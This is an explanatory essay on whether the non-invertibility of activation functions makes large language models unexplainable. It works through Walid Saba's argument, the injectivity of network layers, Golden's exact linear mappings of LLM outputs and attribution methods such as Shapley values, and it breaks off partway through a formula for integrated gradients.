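# Does the non-invertibility of neural activations make large language models inherently unexplainable?

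## What does a neural network compute, and what would it mean to invert it?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small steps. Each step multiplies some numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple curve. A large language model is a very big network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Anyone who has the model's files can read every number in it, but some critics hold that nobody can explain such a system even in principle. The AI researcher Walid Saba is one of them, and his argument is that the inputs to a step cannot be worked out from its result.

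*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a certain way, which takes more than looking at its outputs. An explanation must at least answer why or how a model produced some output, but people disagree about what a good answer must contain.

### Units and layers

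The smallest part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers x₁ to xₙ. It has a weight for each of them, and one further number, the bias b. From these it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The total z is called the pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to z, and the result is the unit's activation. The network's designers choose the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases automatically, adjusting them little by little to improve the network's predictions.

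A layer is a set of units that all work on the same inputs. Its output is a vector, a list with one number per unit. Without the nonlinearity between layers, a network would be no more powerful than a single layer, because any stack of weighted sums collapses into one weighted sum, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

### From a prompt to the next token

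Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which layers of ordinary units alternate with layers that combine information from different positions in the text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "So long and thanks for", which the model should continue with "all".

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector the model learned for that token in training, and adds information about the token's position. These vectors had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models.

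The vectors then go through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token it computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies the query of i entry by entry with the key of each token j up to and including i, then adds up the products and divides by a constant to get a score for j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "chicken" and "road" get large weights when the model updates "it", since at that point the pronoun could refer to either.

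The feedforward layer, also known as the MLP block, contains the units described above and processes each token position separately. In the original transformer, 2,048 units each took a weighted sum of the 512 entries and applied ReLU, and a second set of weighted sums converted their outputs back to 512 entries.

Neither layer replaces the vector that it receives. It adds its output to it. If h is the vector at some position when it enters a block, then

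h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. (Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out, as it does a rescaling step before each layer.) The running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers. It does no processing of its own, and all communication between layers passes through it. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state.

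After the last block, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token, say "all", appends it to the text and runs the procedure again.

### Injective, surjective, invertible

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Doubling is injective, but squaring is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it, so under squaring the preimage of 9 is {3, −3} and the preimage of −1 is empty. A function is surjective onto a set if every value in that set is the output of some input. Rounding down is surjective onto the whole numbers but not injective, because 4.1 and 4.7 both become 4.

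In textbooks, a function is invertible only if it is both injective (different inputs give different outputs) and surjective (every possible output comes from some input). Hardly any functions in machine learning meet that standard, but recovering inputs only requires injectivity on the inputs under discussion, since nobody needs to trace back a vector that never occurs as an output. Squaring, for example, is invertible in this sense on the non-negative numbers. Badger (2026) distinguishes the two notions in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, and remarks that typical language models are not invertible in the strict sense, but that practically all of them are injective on any finite set of inputs in use today.

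Activation functions differ a good deal on this score.

| Activation function | Formula | Two inputs with the same output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if z is positive, otherwise 0 | −3 and −1 both give 0 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.5 and about −1.05 both give about −0.154 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −1 and about −1.6 both give about −0.269 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | none |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z is positive, otherwise 0.01z | none |

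ReLU loses no information when the pre-activation is positive, so an output of 2 can only have come from an input of 2. But an output of 0 could have come from 0 or any negative number.

GELU leaves at most two possible inputs for any output, whereas ReLU can leave an infinite range. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined GELU as z times Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is no greater than z. They pointed out that the function is non-monotonic, meaning that it does not always rise as z rises. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that GELU is negative for every negative input, reaches its minimum at a negative input, and approaches 0 as the input becomes very negative. The minimum is about −0.17. Every output between that and 0 comes from exactly two inputs, and every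 other output comes from one.

Tanh and leaky ReLU are always increasing, so each output comes from only one input. You can undo leaky ReLU, for example, by keeping the positive outputs and multiplying the negative ones by 100. Both functions are nonlinear, so nonlinearity alone doesn't destroy information. However, language models in use generally have activation functions that can give the same output for different inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) lists the activation functions of 18 well-known models. All 18 use GELU, SiLU or a gated version of one of them, in which the model multiplies the activation by a second weighted sum.

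Different inputs also merge in the weighted sum, before the activation function is applied, and more merging happens there than in the activation function itself. Take a unit with weights 2 and 1 and bias −1, so that z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The inputs (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 5) all give z = 4, as does every other point on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 5, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. With a thousand inputs, the preimage of a single z has 999 dimensions, whatever activation function follows.

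Other components also merge values. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) come out practically the same. Softmax gives identical weights for the scores (1, 2) and (11, 12), because it depends only on the differences between scores.

### What is there to recover?

"Inverting" a network can refer to at least four different tasks, and success or failure at one implies little about the others.

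The narrowest kind of inversion is to recover one unit's inputs from its activation. The arithmetic above shows that this is impossible for any unit with two or more inputs that can vary freely, even if its activation function is invertible, as tanh is.

A whole layer's activations can determine its inputs even when a single unit's activation cannot, because the units weight the same inputs differently. If a second unit, with z = x₁ − x₂, is added to the one with z = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, the pre-activations 4 and −2 can only come from the input (1, 3). But ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the input (0, 5) also produces the activations 4 and 0. A third unit, with z = x₂ − x₁, distinguishes the two inputs, since it gives 2 for (1, 3) and 5 for (0, 5). With these three units the layer is injective on all inputs for which 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024)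 gives the general rule. On suitably shaped sets of inputs, a ReLU layer is injective exactly when, for every input in the set, the units that ReLU leaves active supply enough independent equations to solve for it. Whether a layer is injective therefore depends on its weights, its biases and which inputs can occur.

Pairing opposite units also works for GELU. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so subtracting the outputs of two units with opposite weights and biases recovers the pre-activation z, which either output alone might not determine.

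A third target is the prompt that produced a hidden state. The possible inputs here are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length, rather than arbitrary vectors. A function can be many-to-one over all vectors and still be injective on this restricted set. For example, if x₁ and x₂ must be digits from 0 to 9, the weighted sum 10x₁ + x₂ identifies both of them, since only 4 and 7 give 47. If they could be any real numbers, infinitely many pairs would give 47. Nikolaou and colleagues can therefore acknowledge that components of the transformer are non-injective and still prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states.

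Recovering a prompt from a hidden state is also a different problem from recovering it from a predicted token. Many prompts have "all" as their most probable continuation, so nobody could identify the right one from that word alone.

Last, one might want to know the steps of the computation. Suppose a program receives 3 and 4 and returns 12. It may have added 3 four times or looked up the answer in a table. Knowing the inputs isn't enough to tell which, but someone who watches the program run can tell without inverting anything. A language model's operator can likewise save every intermediate number as the model runs. But "step" can also mean something larger. To complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "keys" and disregard "cabinet", and a log of billions of multiplications does not directly show how it does that. Finding these larger steps in the log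 is a different task from recovering inputs.

### Recoverable in what sense?

An injective function's output determines its input, but that doesn't mean anyone can find the input. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens. If each leads to a different hidden state, one could in principle recover a prompt by running the model on every candidate and comparing the results, but no computer will ever finish that search. An efficient method has to use some structure in the model to skip nearly all the candidates. Badger gives a third definition of invertibility, under which a model is invertible only if someone can feasibly find a working inverse. He takes "feasibly" to mean with about 96 hours of computation on a V100, an older graphics processor.

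Limited numerical precision can also prevent inversion. In common 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(20) both round to exactly 1, although their mathematical values differ. Leaky ReLU turns −3 and −1 into −0.03 and −0.01, so an error of 0.02 in the output is enough to confuse the two, and inverting the function magnifies any error on the negative side a hundredfold. Recovery under noise depends on how far apart the outputs for different inputs are. If no two outputs are closer than some distance Δ, picking the nearest candidate gives the right input as long as the error stays below Δ/2. If some pairs are closer together than the rounding error, an injective function can be as useless for recovery as one that gives the same output for both inputs.

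## What is the argument that networks cannot be explained?

Saba first set out his argument in full in a post titled *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn* on the blog of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The post is about deep neural networks in general. His later papers date it to 14 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Papers and further posts in 2023 and 2024 extended the argument to language models.

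The new research mentioned in Saba's title is *Semantics and explanation* by Browne and Swift (2020). Saba takes his first premise from that paper, but his conclusion is not in it.

### Why explanation needs meaning

Browne and Swift started from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a system to decide otherwise. In their example, which comes from Sandra Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells a customer that it refused a loan because the customer earned £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. Suppose a network f puts an input x in class y. To find a counterfactual, a program looks for the nearest input x′ that the network puts in some other class y′:

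minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d measures the distance between two inputs. Researchers had been solving the same problem since 2014, but to find adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies with high confidence after changes too small for people to notice. The same calculation therefore gives a helpful explanation of a loan decision and a baffling error on a photograph.

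Wachter and colleagues knew this and suggested two differences. They said that work on adversarial examples used the wrong distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and that the altered pictures could not occur in the real world. Browne and Swift reject both suggestions. Other researchers had fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and a one-pixel change explains nothing either. Adversarial pictures also still fool networks after someone prints them out and photographs the print. Browne and Swift argue that the important difference is that income means something to the customer and the redness of one pixel doesn't. They conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics".

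They use "semantics" to mean the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Their standard is fairly modest, in that a hidden unit (one between the input and the output) means "whiskers" to the extent that its activation reliably correlates with whiskers.

If researchers knew what the hidden units meant, they could look for counterfactuals among those units instead of the pixels. In an example invented by Browne and Swift, a network labelled an image "building" because hidden unit 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labelled the image "car".

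Browne and Swift left open whether real networks allow this. Researchers had found a unit that responded to several kinds of sports balls, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Browne and Swift wrote that either the tools to discover the meanings did not exist yet or there were no meanings to discover. Researchers would have to find them or "concede defeat". In 2022, Saba advised conceding defeat because he thought nobody could ever find them.

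### Inference in reverse

For Saba, explaining a decision means retracing the steps that led to it, which he calls "inference in reverse". A later post, *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* (2024), states that explaining why F(x₁, …, xₙ) produced y requires accounting for every step of the computation in terms of the original inputs.

Symbolic programs, which manipulate expressions by explicit rules, let people trace a result back to its parts because they record how the parts were combined. To evaluate 3 × (5 + 2), such a program builds a syntax tree with the multiplication at the top, 3 on one branch, and the sum of 5 and 2 on the other. Anyone can follow the tree down from the top to see which numbers and operations produced 21.

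Networks, according to Saba, have nothing like it. He takes up unit 41435 from Browne and Swift's example and supposes that it has only two inputs and uses ReLU. If it outputs 0.87, then (leaving out the bias, as he does) w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0.87. Infinitely many values of x₁, x₂, w₁ and w₂ satisfy this. Inputs of 1 and 1 with weights of 0.5 and 0.37 do, and so do inputs of 2 and 0.1 with weights of 0.4 and 0.7. (In a trained network the weights are fixed and known, so only x₁ and x₂ are really in question.) Saba infers that nobody can get any meaning out of a unit, or out of any collection of units. He then states the argument formally:

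1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality, meaning that one can get back from a compound to the parts that made it up.
3. Composition in deep neural networks is irreversible.

Therefore, nobody can explain a deep neural network. He credits the first premise to Browne and Swift and the other two to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that networks cannot represent structure the way a language does.

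Saba repeatedly calls the decomposition of an output "undecidable", which is the wrong word. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly, and the standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Checking whether some given inputs produce 0.87 takes only two multiplications and an addition. Saba seems to mean that the output underdetermines the decomposition, with more unknowns than equations, since he adds that the number of possible decompositions is infinite. The difference matters because more equations can resolve underdetermination, while nothing can resolve undecidability. This is how several units together can identify an input that none of them identifies alone.

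### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is that explanation requires semantics, semantics requires invertible composition, and networks don't have invertible composition, so nobody can explain them. This form is valid, but the conclusion follows only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and "invertible" and "semantics" both change meaning between premises.

"Invertible" could mean that the result alone determines its parts, or that the parts are still available from somewhere. In the first sense, the 0.87 example does show that a single unit's composition is irreversible, since 0.87 does not determine x₁ and x₂. But arithmetic is irreversible in that sense too, because 21 can come from 20 + 1 or 7 × 3 as well as from 3, 5 and 2. By Saba's second premise, arithmetic would then have no semantics, which he can't accept, since arithmetic is his model of a computation that people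 can explain. In the second sense, arithmetic is invertible because a symbolic program keeps the tree that leads back to the parts. But then the 0.87 example is not evidence against networks, because whoever runs the network can keep the inputs.

The argument also uses "semantics" in two senses. Browne and Swift's unit means "hubcap" if it responds reliably to hubcaps, and it can do that whether or not anyone can recover its inputs. A smoke alarm reliably indicates smoke, although nobody can tell from the noise what is burning. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the semantics of a language, in which the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are arranged. Semantics in that sense may require that the parts be recoverable, but it doesn't follow that a hubcap detector's inputs must be recoverable too.

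The argument also jumps from one unit with two inputs to every collection of units. The 2022 post says that a collection of hidden units usually represents some salient feature, such as a cat's whiskers, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that no collection of units yields any meaning.

### The argument applied to language models

Saba's papers on language models remove one of these problems by changing the argument. In *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models*, Saba (2023) wrote that a computation is explainable if it is invertible or if some symbolic structure, such as a syntax tree, holds a "semantic map" of it. This wording gives two sufficient conditions but leaves room for others. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (Saba, 2023) rules out any others, stating that explanation is possible only in these two ways and that deep networks offer neither.

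With this condition, Saba can say why people can explain how a program got 21. But non-invertibility alone is no longer enough to show that networks cannot be explained. He also has to show that they lack a semantic map, and in his 2024 post on "colorless green" networks he counts a computation graph among the structures that can serve as one. A computation graph records which operations a program performed on which numbers. Standard software for training neural networks routinely builds one to calculate how to adjust the weights.

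His best reply is that such a graph is a map but not a semantic one. People know what the leaves of a syntax tree mean, such as "3" and "5", but nobody has labelled the millions of numbers in a network's graph. Saba (2024) comes close to this reply in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'*. He argues that networks are unexplainable partly because of non-invertibility and partly because they spread what they represent over many units, and so cannot maintain a symbolic structure that preserves a semantic map. For the second reason he cites the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who argued in 1990 that distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic.

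The same papers rely heavily on the idea that a network's parts mean nothing. In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023), Saba argues that whatever a language model knows about language is buried in billions of "microfeatures", his term for the weights, none of which is meaningful on its own. He concludes that such models are "hopelessly unexplainable". His post *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (from about September 2024, since it discusses OpenAI's o1 as the latest release) adds that once a network has "crushed" its input into subcomponents, the original components are "lost".

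It is plausible that no single weight means anything, but that isn't enough to support Saba's conclusion. Letters such as "b" mean nothing on their own, yet they combine into meaningful words such as "bread". Saba needs the stronger claim that no combination of weights or activations has a meaning that people could discover, and Browne and Swift left that open.

The September 2024 post also describes two robots that evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit rules for addition and multiplication. The other learned from examples, and it answers by looking up the most similar one in a kind of "fuzzy" table. Saba writes that only the robot with rules can explain its answer, because only it understands arithmetic.

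But the question there is whether a system can explain itself, and someone else may still be able to explain a system that can't. A pocket calculator can't explain how it multiplies, but its designers can. Saba himself explains that the second robot works by looking things up. Whether trained networks also work that way depends on what they have learned, and his evidence is thin. In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* he cites a remark by Stephen Wolfram, the founder of a software company, that a network which works well is comparable in size to its training data. Saba takes this as a sign that the models memorise word sequences. But the sizes are not comparable for Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 2,000 for each weight.

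That paper also criticizes language models because, unlike F = ma, they don't explain the phenomenon they model. But researchers could still explain a model that fails as a theory of language. In the 2024 posts, Saba also claims that language models cannot plan and that AI will never replace programmers. Neither claim is a premise of the argument, and both reflect an outdated view of what models can do, since models now complete a day's worth of skilled software work.

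### Tracing a layer that cannot be reversed

Some researchers who build explanation methods also link irreversibility to unexplainability. In *Linear Lens*, Danish, Aziz and colleagues (2026) write that a layer is fully explainable before the activation function but afterwards becomes "both theoretically and practically irreversible and unexplainable". Their method still explains such layers by using the pre-activations, which they call "fully traceable".

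For each unit i in the first layer and each input feature j, the method multiplies the input by its weight, ignores the sign, and averages over the m examples in the data:

μⱼᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ |xₖⱼ Wᵢⱼ|

Dividing these averages by the unit's total turns them into shares that add up to 1. A unit that gets nearly all its input from one feature is "monosemantic", one that depends on several is "polysemantic", and one whose shares are spread very evenly is "dead". The method classifies units by comparing the entropy of their shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, with the layer's average. Units whose entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average count as monosemantic, and those more than 1.645 above it count as dead.

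Danish and colleagues tested this on ten datasets of household energy use and found that most first-layer units were polysemantic. That result reveals little about the networks. About 90% of the values in any normal distribution lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the classification would put most units in the middle group almost regardless of how they responded.

Their argument for why pre-activations still matter after the nonlinearity also has a gap. They argue that because functions such as ReLU and tanh preserve order, the feature that contributes most before the function is applied also contributes most afterwards. But the function acts on the total, not on each contribution, so preserving the order of totals doesn't establish the order of contributions within one total. They acknowledge that the output is a single number that nobody can decompose directly, and that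 ReLU can flatten negative values. The argument also doesn't cover GELU, which doesn't preserve order.

The tracing doesn't depend on that argument. In the earlier example of a unit with weights 2 and 1 and bias −1, the inputs 1 and 3 contribute 2 and 3 to the pre-activation of 4. Nobody can recover those contributions from the 4 alone, but anyone who kept the inputs can calculate them. The weighted sum is also many-to-one, so if a layer is "fully explainable" at that stage, as Danish and colleagues hold, invertibility can't be the reason.

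The trace is informative in their case because each input to the first layer is a named quantity in a dataset. In the middle of a language model, a unit's inputs are the activations of other units, so a list of their contributions contains only numbers without names.

### Four claims in one argument

Saba's texts run together four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Saba's wording |
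|---|---|---|
| Information loss | Different inputs give the same output, so the output doesn't identify the input | The original components are "lost" |
| Non-unique decomposition | There are many ways to write a result in terms of parts | Decomposition is "undecidable" |
| Parts without meaning | A network's parts stand for nothing that people would recognise | Microfeatures are "semantically meaningless" |
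| Explanation as reversal | To explain an output is to work back from it to the inputs | "Inference in reverse" |

Whether a network loses information is a mathematical and empirical question. Even where no information is lost, there can be more than one way to decompose an activation. Doubling is injective, so an output of 6 can only come from 3, but 6 can still be written as 1 + 5 or 2 + 4. Similarly, the vector (3, 5) is both (3, 0) + (0, 5) and (1, 1) + (2, 4). A proof that hidden states identify their prompts would therefore refute the claim that information is lost at that level, but not the claim that decomposition is non-unique.

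Whether the parts have meaning is also a separate question. Someone could recover every pixel of an image exactly and still have only the kind of explanation that Browne and Swift describe, one in terms of redness values that helps nobody. The idea that explaining means reversing is a view about what explanation is, not about networks, so no experiment on a network can confirm it.

Information loss counts against explainability only if explaining a network means working backward through its computation. Otherwise, a record of the forward computation might be enough. The argument that the network's parts lack meaning doesn't depend on this assumption, because even with a complete record, people need steps they can understand.

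The strongest version of Saba's argument probably drops the 0.87 example. In this version, engineers can save every number a model computes, but the numbers don't come divided into meaningful parts. There are infinitely many ways to divide a vector into components. If nothing in the network favours one of them, then any labels researchers attach reflect their own choice of division rather than what the model computed. Unlike the 0.87 example, this version depends on what researchers find inside trained models.

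## Can an output be traced back to the inputs that produced it?

Saba's 0.87 example is easy to solve for someone who has the weights and has saved the inputs.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.3, the bias is 0 and the saved inputs are 1.2 and 0.9. Then

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87

The unit computed 0.87 by adding 0.60 from the first input and 0.27 from the second, although, as Saba points out, infinitely many other sums also come to 0.87.

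Even someone who can't see the inputs may be able to work them out. Suppose a second unit reads the same inputs with weights 0.2 and −0.1, and its pre-activation is 0.15. Now there are two equations:

0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.87

0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂ = 0.15

Three times the second plus the first gives 1.1x₁ = 1.32, so x₁ is 1.2 and x₂ must be 0.9. The solution is unique because neither pair of weights is a multiple of the other. Both totals are positive, so ReLU would pass them on unchanged, and the activations alone would be enough. (Whether a whole language model preserves its prompt in this way is a separate question.)

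### What a saved record is worth

Saved inputs let us trace 0.87 back to the values that produced it, just as the syntax tree lets us trace 21 in a symbolic program. A sceptic can still object that nobody knows what 1.2 and 0.9 represent in the middle of a network, so learning that one of them contributed 0.60 explains very little. Keeping better records of the computation won't answer that objection.

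However, people understand what some numbers in a language model represent. The inputs represent the tokens of the prompt, and the outputs are scores for possible next tokens. If someone could trace a score back to the tokens, people would understand both ends of the trace, even if they didn't understand the middle. This is difficult because the trace has to pass through dozens of nonlinear layers.

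### Exact traces through ReLU

Once the input is known, a ReLU unit multiplies its pre-activation by a fixed number, which is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take the three units from the earlier example, with pre-activations 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Add an output unit that weights their activations by 1, 5 and 3. For the input (1, 3) the pre-activations are 4, −2 and 2, ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the output is 4 + 0 + 6 = 10. The second unit is off, so one can leave it out and multiply out the rest:

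(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3(x₂ − x₁) = −x₁ + 4x₂ − 1

At (1, 3) this gives −1 + 12 − 1 = 10. The first input contributed −1, the second 12 and the bias −1, and these contributions are exact.

The same procedure works for any number of layers. At a given input x, every ReLU network equals

f(x) = A(x)x + b(x)

The matrix A(x) is the product of the network's weight matrices, with zeros in place of the units that are off. The vector b(x) is the contribution from the biases. Both depend on x only through which units are on. The input (0, 5) leaves the same two units on as (1, 3), so the same formula gives the right answer, 19. The input (3, 1) turns the second unit on and the third off. The formula is then 7x₁ − 4x₂ − 1, which gives 16; the old formula would have given 0.

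Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, split the bias term further, giving each unit's bias its own share of the output. They extended the method to smooth activation functions by replacing the curve with its tangent at the current pre-activation and counting the tangent's offset as another bias. They found that in practical image networks, similar hidden offsets, such as the running averages in normalisation layers, are often much larger than the ordinary biases. A trace that lists only the inputs can therefore leave out a large part of the output.

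### Freezing a language model

Language models are harder to trace because they use smooth activation functions, attention and normalisation, none of which is a simple switch. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) presents a way to trace them exactly. Many of these models have no biases in their weighted sums, and each nonlinear operation can be written as a linear term multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records these factors, and treats them as constants.

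| Operation | Frozen at its recorded value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation: x / √var(x) | The divisor √var(x) | x divided by a constant |
| SiLU: z · sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) | z times a constant |
| SwiGLU, a gated SiLU: SiLU(Wx) · Zx | SiLU(Wx) | Zx times a constant |
| Attention: softmax of the scores, times the values | The attention weights | A fixed weighted sum of the value vectors |

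For SiLU with a pre-activation of 1, the sigmoid is about 0.731, so the frozen function is 0.731z. This gives the correct output at z = 1 but generally not at other values of z. GELU works the same way, with Φ(z) as the frozen factor.

The remaining operations, which are the weight matrices and the additions to the residual stream, are linear already. With the factors frozen, the whole model is a chain of matrix multiplications and sums, and one can multiply it out into a single matrix for each token:

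y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token, and y is the vector that the model converts into scores for the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices is 3,072 × 3,072. Golden computes them with standard differentiation software, holding the frozen factors constant. The ordinary derivative doesn't work because it also includes how those factors would change. For SiLU at z = 1, the ordinary derivative is about 0.93, so multiplying it by the input gives about 0.93 instead of the actual output, 0.731.

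Golden tried this on the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the sum of the traced parts matched the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. The revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, as expected if rounding is its only source.

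The output of a modern language model can be written exactly as a sum of contributions from the tokens of its prompt. This is a counterexample to the claim that nonlinearity makes such a sum impossible.

### What the matrices contain

Golden also found that the matrices are much simpler than their size suggests. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The strength of each part is called its singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. It is 1 if only one part has a nonzero strength, and 3,072 if all the parts of a matrix of that size are equally strong. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

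Some of the strongest directions have recognisable meanings. Golden looked up which tokens each direction most resembles. For the prompt about the bridge, output directions in the later layers matched words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "only", though some matched fragments of program code with no obvious connection to bridges. Those in the early layers were unintelligible. This partly answers the sceptic who wants meanings, but only for a few directions, and the matches are noisy.

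The exact match is weak evidence that Golden's matrices describe the model's computation. For any input vector x and output vector y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y, and its stable rank is exactly 1. Anyone who has x and y can write down that matrix without knowing anything about the model. Stronger evidence is that Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights and that the same procedure reproduces the output of every layer.

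A pilot experiment suggests that these matrices also capture something that holds beyond one prompt. Golden took the matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" from an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed its effect into a run on the prompt "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas before it had described a scene from an earlier question. Golden gives only one example for each of three models, so this is weak evidence.

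The matrices describe only one prediction and have to be recomputed for every prompt, since a new prompt changes the attention weights, the divisors and all the other frozen factors. A ReLU network keeps the same formula throughout a region of inputs, but a language model has no such region because the sigmoid in SiLU changes whenever its input does. Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear and notes that the matrices are very different even for nearby inputs. Computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about ten seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

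Approximate linear descriptions can hold across more inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) examined the ordinary derivatives of single layers in Gemma-2-2B and found that a few directions dominate them, in a similar pattern across inputs. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes a 32-dimensional linear approximation of GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model. On tasks such as detecting irony or toxic language, the approximation predicted almost perfectly how adding a vector at a given layer shifts the output. These results describe how a model responds to changes in its activations, but they don't show how much each token contributed to an output.

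### What freezing leaves out

A frozen trace shows what passed through the model's gates but not why they were open. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the trace would show how much the value vector of "chicken" contributed to "it". Because the trace treats attention weights as constants, it wouldn't show what made the model give "chicken" a large one.

The choice of what to freeze is also partly arbitrary. SwiGLU multiplies two terms that both depend on the input. Suppose a unit outputs SiLU(x₁) · x₂. Golden freezes the first term, which assigns the whole output to x₂ and nothing to x₁. One could equally well freeze x₂ and the sigmoid inside SiLU, which would assign the whole output to x₁ and reproduce it just as exactly.

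Saba is right that an output has no unique decomposition into contributions from its inputs, and saving more intermediate results doesn't change this. People can agree on the weights, the inputs and every intermediate result and still disagree about how much each input contributed.

### Two inputs that are both needed

The smallest example is a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the input (1, 1), its output is 1. Changing either input to 0 makes the output 0, so neither input is enough to produce the output on its own.

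| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of the bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input at a time | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Frozen gate | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Removing either input reduces the output to zero, so by that measure each input is responsible for all of it, and the shares add up to twice the output. Freezing the gate replaces ReLU with multiplication by 1, which leaves x₁ + x₂ − 1.

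Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much each one changes the output, and average over all possible orders. Here, whichever input comes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for input j among d inputs, as the popular method SHAP uses it:

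Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over all sets J of inputs that don't include j. The value v(J) is the average output when the inputs in J keep their actual values and the others vary. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of J come before j.

Integrated gradients start from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the slope of the output along the way:

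IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

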